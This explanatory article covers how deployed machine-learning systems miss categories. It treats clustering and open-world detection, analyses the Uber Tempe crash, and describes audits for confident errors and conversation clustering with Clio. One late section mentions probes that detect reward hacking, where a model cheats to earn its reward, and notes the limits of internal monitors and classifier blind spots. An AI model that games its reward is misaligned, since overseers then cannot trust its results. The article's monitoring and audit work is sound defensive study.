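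A coordinating model decides which agent to run next. It normally stops when the auditor can place more than 85% of new texts with high confidence and the critic has no serious objections. A cheaper model then sorts the whole collection using only the category names and definitions. On seven public collections, the resulting groupings matched human categories better than those from earlier methods. Their average adjusted Rand index, which measures how far two groupings agree beyond chance, was 47% above the next best. The collections have been public for years, so some of the category lists may have been in the models' training data.

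The auditor's "none" answer is probably the most useful part for someone looking for missing categories, because it keeps the new list open to additions.

### One set of inputs, several category systems

Clustering can't determine how fine the categories should be or which properties should define them. Vaze and colleagues point out that the same photographs of cars could be labelled by manufacturer, model or variant, so the number of classes depends on which labels are used.

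Categories can also cut across one another. Suppose a traffic camera has rejected equal numbers of four kinds of vehicle, and two groups of people want to use the results:

| Rejected vehicle | Licensing office | Injury researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Electric unicycle | Motorised | Unicycle |
| Pedal unicycle | Unpowered | Unicycle |
| Electric skateboard | Motorised | Skateboard |
| Ordinary skateboard | Unpowered | Skateboard |

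Each system has two categories and sorts every vehicle correctly for its own purpose. But a clustering that matched the licensing office's categories perfectly would score 50% against the injury researchers' labels, which is no better than guessing.

Without labels, the clusters depend largely on the choice of encoder. Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023) tested this in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* with Clevr-4, a set of computer-generated images they built. The images can be grouped by the shape, texture, colour or number of the objects. Each grouping has ten classes, and an image's class in one gives no clue to its class in another. Clustering with features from the encoder DINOv2 recovered the shape classes with 98% accuracy but scored only 12–13% on each of the other three groupings, where guessing would give about 10%. Clustering with features from another encoder,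 MAE, did best on colour.

Labelled examples can steer the grouping. After training with labels for five of the ten colours, a method that started from DINOv2 reached 87% on colour. It reached only 51% on the number of objects, compared with 68% for a small network with no pretraining. *GET* (2024) reports nearly 99% on shape, colour and number with CLIP, though texture remained harder. With language models, a user can state the purpose in words. For example, *Agentic Clustering* accepts an instruction such as "cluster by issue type" and a range for the number of categories. *Universal Guideline-Driven Image Clustering via a Hybrid LLM Agent* (2026) warns that ambiguous guidelines can produce clusters the user didn't intend, and found that feedback on 20 examples improved the results significantly.

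The people who will act on the categories should therefore choose the system, because only they know which differences change what they do. A specialist should check that the categories are real and that others can apply them consistently. If two groups need different systems, as with the unicycles, a database that stores properties separately from classes can hold both.

Reviewers also need to find out what each cluster contains before they turn it into a category:

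| Contents of the cluster | Sign to look for | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New class, such as foxes | No existing label is true of the members, and reviewers agree on what they share | Add the class if anyone would treat its members differently |
| Subclass, such as pugs | An existing label, "dog", is true of every member | Keep "dog", and add "pug" beneath it only if someone needs it |
| Mixture, such as foxes and wolves | Reviewers suggest different names, or the cluster divides cleanly when k is larger | Split it, then check each part |
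| Artefact, such as dim photographs | The members share a camera, time of day or style, but not a kind of object | Add no class; collect more varied training images |

### Finding an object before naming it

So far, each input has been a single item. A street photograph may contain a dozen objects, and a detector must draw a box around each one before it can label any. Unknown classes are harder for detectors because people annotate only the known classes in the training photographs. If a zebra stands beside an annotated horse, training treats the zebra as background, so the detector learns to ignore zebras.

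Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, described this problem and extended open-world recognition to detectors. Their detector has an early stage that proposes boxes likely to contain an object of any kind. During training, they label the highest-scoring proposals that don't overlap an annotated object as "unknown". Some of these boxes contain only background, but the method still reduced the number of unknown objects that the detector mistook for known ones from 13,396 to 8,234 in a test with 20 known classes.

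Detectors may have more trouble labelling and reporting unknown objects than finding them. *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traced 15,704 unknown objects through several versions of its detector. When the only labels were known classes, the detector drew a good box around 67% of the unknown objects and gave all of those a known label; it labelled trucks "car" in 66% of cases. When the researchers added a "not known" label, the detector used it for most of these objects but reported only 0.5% of all the unknown ones. The detector keeps only 100 boxes per image, and patches of background filled them because its confidence that they belonged to no known class was even higher.

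Zhang and colleagues addressed this by ranking boxes according to how well they fit an object, whatever the object is. The detector learns this ranking from known objects, and the ranking also works on unknown ones. It then found 43.5% of the unknown objects. Across three benchmarks it found 30% to 44%, compared with 13% to 32% for the strongest earlier detector in each test. Part of the gain comes from assigning more of the 100 boxes to unknown objects, but with equal numbers of such boxes it still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many.

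*NEST* also places each unknown object in a broader category, such as "animal" for a zebra. During training, the system hides a known class such as "giraffe" and learns to place giraffes under "animal" using only the other animal classes. In the test with 60 known classes, the most tried, it chose the right category for about half of the unknown objects it found, which amounted to 27% of all the unknown objects present. A broad category is often enough to act on. For example, a driving system mainly needs to distinguish a zebra, which may move, from a fallen tree, which won't.

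### What a new category costs

Training a network on new classes can destroy its ability to recognize the old ones. After Joseph and colleagues taught a standard detector 20 more classes, its score on the first 20 fell from 56% to 4% in mean average precision, which measures both finding objects and naming them correctly. Retraining briefly on a balanced set of stored examples, at least 50 per class, brought the score back to 51%. With their own detector, 10 examples per class were enough to reach 47%. Storing many more hardly helped the old classes, and with 400 per class the detector misclassified about 50% more unknown objects as known than it did with 50.

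*Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026) reports that replaying old examples often harms the newly learned classes. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) traces forgetting in detectors to the same cause as the ignored zebras. The photographs for the new classes also contain dogs and cars that nobody has annotated this time, so the detector learns to treat them as background. The remedy is to have the previous model label the dogs and cars before training. *REAL-OW* (2026) adds classes without storing any old examples, which could suit a team that isn't allowed to keep its photographs.

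Letting a model produce labels also turns its mistakes into training data. Suppose a cluster of 100 images contains 80 foxes and 20 dogs, and a reviewer names the whole cluster "fox". If the true averages of the two classes are 5 units apart, the new "fox" average is only 4 units from the dog average. The boundary halfway between them moves from 2.5 to 2 units from the dog average, so the system labels more dogs "fox", and those labels may be used in the next round of training. A reviewer who checks 30 random members of a cluster and finds no mistakes can be fairly confident that fewer than 10% are wrong, but checking only the most typical members doesn't justify that confidence.

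When a system adds a category, it also needs to reclassify its older records. Otherwise, if it adds "fox" in June, its reports will show a sudden fall in dogs, although the animals in front of the camera haven't changed. The amount of computation this takes depends on how the system defines its categories, and *Taxi* compares the options. If categories are regions of feature space, the system only has to compare stored vectors with the new averages, which takes little computation, whereas a language model that assigns categories from written definitions has to read every record again.

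A team can save money by rechecking only the class that the model assigned to most inputs from the missing category. In the invented results, the cat–dog model labeled 94% of the foxes "dog", so rechecking the inputs with that label would find most of the foxes. The other 6% would remain in the records as cats.

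## Finding missing categories in a deployed system

A team can add a category only once it knows one is missing. In a deployed system, the first sign may be an accident. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's records.

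### The labels before the crash

Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from the object's past positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
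|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
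| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software relabelled the woman, it discarded her past positions. For most labels, it then predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to show movement, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. It never predicted that she would keep walking across the road.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the woman would have taken harder braking than the software allowed. The software suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent violent reactions to false alarms, then sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

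### Which failures were about categories

The missing case was a combination of a known category and a location, since "pedestrian" was already on the label list. According to the NTSB, the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Even the right label might not have helped, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crossings. It could have predicted her path from her speed, but only if her label had stayed the same.

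The software also mishandled objects labeled "other". It assumed they were stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The label meant "unknown", but the software used it to make a specific prediction, which was wrong.

Discarding the past positions was a fault in record-keeping, but it made the wrong labels much more dangerous. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. Under the software's own limits (braking of at most 7 m/s², increasing by at most 5 m/s² each second), stopping from 45 mph takes about 42 metres, not counting processing time. If the software had predicted her path from all her positions so far, the car might have had room to stop, whatever label the software gave her.

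Other failures had nothing to do with categories. Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The operator spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and said Uber's inadequate safety culture led to several contributing factors.

Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact, as Fortune (2019) reported. But Uber had also changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, so we can learn little from this about how much improving the labels alone would have helped.

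### Step 1: List what the setting contains

An audit for missing categories can begin with a list of what occurs where people use the system. Its writers should not look at the system's label list beforehand. Accident reports, complaints, regional species lists and entries that a form has rejected are good sources. Long experience with a setting is not enough to reveal missing categories. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash there.

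The team then looks for a label for each thing on its list. In the stream survey, comparing the 54 labels with some 1,200 known species would reveal the gap immediately. The list should also pair things with situations, as the Tempe case shows. For each pair, the team asks which label the system would give and what the system would do next. In Tempe, "a person pushing a bicycle, away from a crossing" could plausibly get either "pedestrian" or "bicycle", and the system assigned neither label a goal that involved crossing the road.

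Twenty kinds of thing and ten situations make 200 pairs, so it makes sense to start with the pairs where a mistake would do the most harm. The list will still contain only what somebody thought of, so the next three steps use the system's records to look for the rest.

### Step 2: Look for warning signs in the labels

An object whose label keeps changing may fit none of the system's categories. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software changed the woman's label at least five times, not counting the period when it switched back and forth. A program can easily count these changes if each object keeps the same identifier throughout. Uber's software treated the woman as a new object after a change, so it could not have kept a running count for her. Objects from known categories also change label when they are distant or half hidden, so an object's count is more informative when compared with the counts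 for those objects.

A growing "other" class is another sign of a missing category. Reviewers should read a random sample from it every month and note whether the members resemble one another. A small "other" class is only weak evidence that no category is missing, because the system may be labeling inputs from a missing category, such as foxes, as "dog".

That kind of absorption can make a known class more varied. Suppose a share p of the inputs labelled "dog" are really foxes. Let s² be the average squared distance of dogs from the average dog in feature space, and assume that foxes vary equally around their own average. If the two averages are a distance d apart, the spread of everything labelled "dog" is

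s² + p(1 − p)d²

With s² = 1, p = 5% and d = 3, the spread rises from 1 to 1.43, which a monthly check should catch. With d = 1, it rises by less than 5%, and a change of season or camera could easily cause a rise that small. If the encoder gives foxes and dogs the same features, d is zero and the spread stays the same no matter how many foxes arrive.

### Step 3: Check confident outputs as well as doubtful ones

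Many teams have people check only the outputs the model is unsure about. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes how a person checks a photograph when the model is unsure whether it shows a cat, but nobody checks one that the model labels confidently, even if the label is wrong. Researchers who study these confident mistakes call them "unknown unknowns", whether or not the input belongs to an unknown class.

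The simplest remedy is to review a random sample of accepted inputs. In the earlier example, the system received 10,000 inputs a day and accepted 9,465, including 60 from unknown classes. A reviewer would need to check about 470 of the accepted inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 60. This is feasible, but random sampling becomes impractical when the missed inputs are rarer. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) consider a model that screens web pages for hate speech, which occurs on fewer than 0.1% of pages. If the model misses 5% of it, a reviewer would need to read about 20,000 random pages to find one miss.

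They therefore paid people to look for mistakes. In the first version of their game, workers submitted web addresses and earned up to 50 cents for each page that the model got wrong, but they sometimes waited hours for the result. When the researchers began showing the model's answer immediately, workers submitted harmless pages that the model had flagged, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. The final version made missed hate speech a separate task and paid more when the model had been more confident.

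In this version, the hate-speech model was wrong about 27% of the submitted pages, and a similar model for adult content was wrong about 25%. When reviewers checked samples spread evenly across levels of confidence, they found errors in 9% and 16% of pages, respectively. The model was 100% confident in a quarter of the errors from the game. The comparison is good evidence that people with a reason to search will find confident errors that routine checks miss. It doesn't show that the game takes less work, because the game's percentages leave out pages that workers looked at but didn't submit. It also doesn't show how common an error is in normal use.

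Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the choice of what to check. Their method needs a description of each input, the model's label and its confidence, but no access to the model or its training data:

1. Take the inputs that the model assigned to one important class with confidence above a threshold, which they set at 0.65.
2. Divide these inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description.
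3. Have a reviewer check one input from every group.
4. From then on, choose the group with the highest value of u_i + √(2 ln n / n_i), and check a random input from it.

Here u_i is the share of checks in group i that found an error, n_i is the number of checks in that group, and n is the number in all groups. The square root gives rarely checked groups another turn. Suppose 20 checks in one group have found eight errors and four checks in another have found none. The first group scores 0.40 + 0.56 = 0.96 and the second 0 + 1.26, so the next check goes to the second. (The full method also subtracts the cost of each check and adjusts for groups that shrink as reviewers work through them.)

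In one test, a classifier trained only on black dogs and on cats of other colours labelled many white and brown dogs "cat". The reviewer could check 20% of the confident "cat" labels, and the search chose which ones. It chose many from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and fewer from white cats. It did better than choosing labels at random, taking the least confident labels first, or choosing the images least like the training data.

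These dogs were unusual examples of a known class, so the test is only indirect evidence about missing classes. The search also depends on features that distinguish the errors from correct outputs. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that no method would beat blind search without such features.

A search that returns to wherever it last succeeded may also keep finding the same thing. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, repeated the test with black cats missing from the training data. The first five errors from an ideal version of the earlier search were mostly tabbies near a cage. Bansal and Weld therefore give a set of errors S the value

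Σ_x c_x · max_{q in S} sim(x, q)

where c_x is the model's confidence about input x, and sim(x, q) measures how similar x is to an error q that reviewers have already found. A second error that is almost identical to the first adds almost nothing. On four datasets, their search scored 24–46% higher than the earlier one and reached 48–74% of what a search that knew every error in advance could achieve. They were scoring it by the quantity it was built to maximise, so a win was likely. Still, this quantity suits a hunt for missing categories, in which the first fox matters much more than the tenth.

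The two approaches can also work together. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* derives simple rules that approximate a model's confident predictions and has workers challenge them. For example, most people given the rule "pointed ears mean cat" would soon think of a fox as a counterexample.

### Step 4: Group the raw inputs without using the labels

The last step is to group the inputs themselves, without using the system's labels, by the discovery methods described earlier. The largest published example is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first answers an open question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Clio turns the answers into vectors and groups them with k-means. A language model then names each group from a sample and helps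 arrange the groups into a hierarchy.

The answers don't have to come from a fixed list of labels, but the choice of question still limits what the groups can show. For example, grouping conversations by task may not reveal a new kind of user, so it's worth running the analysis with several questions. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that it costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so repeating it is affordable.

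In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio placed 94% under the right broad topic, compared with 5% for guessing. The researchers had generated these conversations from a list of topics, so the result is better evidence that Clio can recover clear subjects than that it can notice a small, unexpected one.

The comparison with Anthropic's safety classifiers is better evidence. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared the average rating of each group with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements were the useful part:

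- The classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.
- They often missed translations of sexually explicit text.
- They wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, as well as the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

Nobody had to name these kinds of conversation beforehand to find that the classifiers handled them badly. But the ratings came from a language model, so they would miss any harm that the model also failed to recognise.

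Grouping inputs can reveal patterns that no single input contains. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, but Anthropic's investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated, and removed them.

**Rare kinds.** Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Its privacy rules make rare cases even harder to find by removing small groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on such systems, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of the cut-off. Anthropic keeps small groups in safety investigations but restricts who can see the results. A team looking for missing categories has the same reason to keep them.

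Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes using a newer tool, Anthropic Insights, to analyze 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.002% of them broke Anthropic's election rules, which is five conversations if the percentage refers to the whole sample. A minimum group size of 50 would have hidden them, so finding so few probably requires knowing what to look for.

Rare failures may also become a larger part of the problem as models improve. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which automatically searches for language model mistakes, found that the failures of newer Mistral and GPT models formed fewer and tighter clusters. One cluster was about hyperfine splitting, a topic in atomic physics that a random sample of ordinary questions would rarely include.

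**Inputs that contain several topics.** If each input gets only one label, a familiar category can hide a missing one. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) started with 90,048 support chats, each filed under one of seven headings, including "Others". A language model extracted almost 148,200 concerns, about 1.6 per chat. Grouping the concerns instead of the chats can reveal a customer's second problem.

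**Unstable or vague names.** When language models invent labels for a collection, shuffling the data changes the labels, according to *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025). A team can repeat the grouping on shuffled data and give priority to groups that return. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which studies why teams of AI agents fail, uses a prompt about what went wrong that doesn't suggest any types of failure. It also bans vague labels such as "verification", which would have merged quite different problems.

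Once the groups have names, the team can check which groups are missing from its list from step 1 and which items on the list match no group. *LOGOS* (2025) did this with a human-written list of failure types. Eight groups, including mistakes in handling logins and permissions, were missing from the list. Two listed types, conversation resets and withheld information, matched no group. Groups missing from the list are candidates for new categories. If a listed type matches no group, it may be rare, or the grouping may have missed it.

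People outside the team may ask better questions about the same data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies for Anthropic Insights, and Anthropic collected the data for them.

A team can compare methods for this step by counting how many items a reviewer reads before finding the first real problem. *Hodoscope* (2026) uses this measure for a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by AI agents without preset types. If nine of 10,000 actions are problems, a reviewer who reads in random order will need to read about 1,000 on average to reach the first. A ranking that puts the first problem 50th cuts that work to a twentieth, although it may still place the other eight far down the list.

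### Signals from inside the model

All four steps work from inputs and outputs. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity might catch unfamiliar inputs sooner. One candidate uses a sparse autoencoder, the kind of learned dictionary with which Ferrando and colleagues found signs of unfamiliar names. If x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction of an internal vector x, the share that it fails to rebuild is

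‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

Suppose a model's internal vectors have three numbers, and its dictionary covers only the first two, which represent pointed ears and long muzzles. For an aeroplane with the vector (2, 0.5, 1.5), the dictionary leaves 35% of the squared length unexplained, so the monitor flags it. For a fox with the vector (0.3, 3, 0.1), it leaves only 0.1% unexplained, so the fox passes as a dog.

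*Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, described earlier, gives some support for this idea in image recognition. But a dictionary can rebuild ordinary inputs imperfectly, which causes false alarms. It may also miss a new combination of familiar parts, such as a woman with a bicycle on a stretch of road without a crossing, because it can rebuild the combination very well.

Success with other internal monitors doesn't show that they can find missing categories, because they are often built to detect something people have already named. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026), for example, describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. Like the oracle test, this shows that a model's internal state contains information about a chosen target, but it is little evidence about kinds of input for which nobody has trained a probe.

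Expectations for sparse autoencoder dictionaries have fallen. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for them on practical tasks, then announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it was moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models.

Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says internal monitors are becoming more urgent partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Tools that translate internal activity into words now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These monitors look for unwanted behaviour by the model, and nothing in that record suggests that they would be more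 dependable at finding missing categories. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

A team trying an internal signal should test it on the same unknown classes as its existing detector and keep it only if it catches inputs the detector misses. With text, the team should also compare the signal with simple features of the wording, as Kazei did.

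### What the system should do with a flag

A system that can't tell a fox from a dog can **use a coarser label**, such as "mammal", and may still be right. But the coarse label can be wrong too, as the broad categories from the object detector *NEST* often were. What the software assumes about a label's members matters just as much as whether the label is correct. Uber's "other" was as coarse as a label can be, but it failed because the software assumed everything in it was stationary. For every coarse label, the team should write down what the system will assume about its members and check that the assumption would be safe even in the worst case.

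**A car can act on position and motion alone.** It can detect that an object is approaching without identifying it. Something five metres from the car's lane and moving towards it at 1.4 metres per second will reach the lane in about 3.6 seconds. To calculate this, the system must keep an object's past positions when its label changes. The method fails for stationary objects that are about to move, such as a deer at the roadside, and for objects that suddenly turn. It can also make a car brake for a drifting plastic bag. It has no obvious equivalent for a single photograph or sentence.

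In a simulation that assumed perfectly working sensors, Volvo tested its own emergency braking system on 20 variations of the woman's movements. The system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. This is better evidence for keeping an independent second system switched on than for acting without categories, because Volvo's system has categories too, including pedestrians and cyclists.

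**Handing over to a person** was Uber's main safeguard. In the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB considers such inattention a typical effect of supervising automation that usually works. An alert at the first "other" label would have given her about five seconds to react, but if labels change this often in normal driving, operators will soon learn to ignore the alerts.

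Handing inputs over to people is much safer when nothing has to happen immediately, as with photographs of insects. But the queue can grow faster than people can clear it. The system must show waiting inputs as unreviewed instead of returning them to their original labels without notice.

When time is short, a system should first respond in a way that is reasonable whatever the object turns out to be. If the car in Tempe had braked gently, at 2 m/s², from when it first labelled the woman "other", it would have slowed from 45 to about 27 mph in four seconds. It would then have been some 36 metres from her, about twice the distance it needed to stop. But slowing for every uncertain object also has risks. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car.
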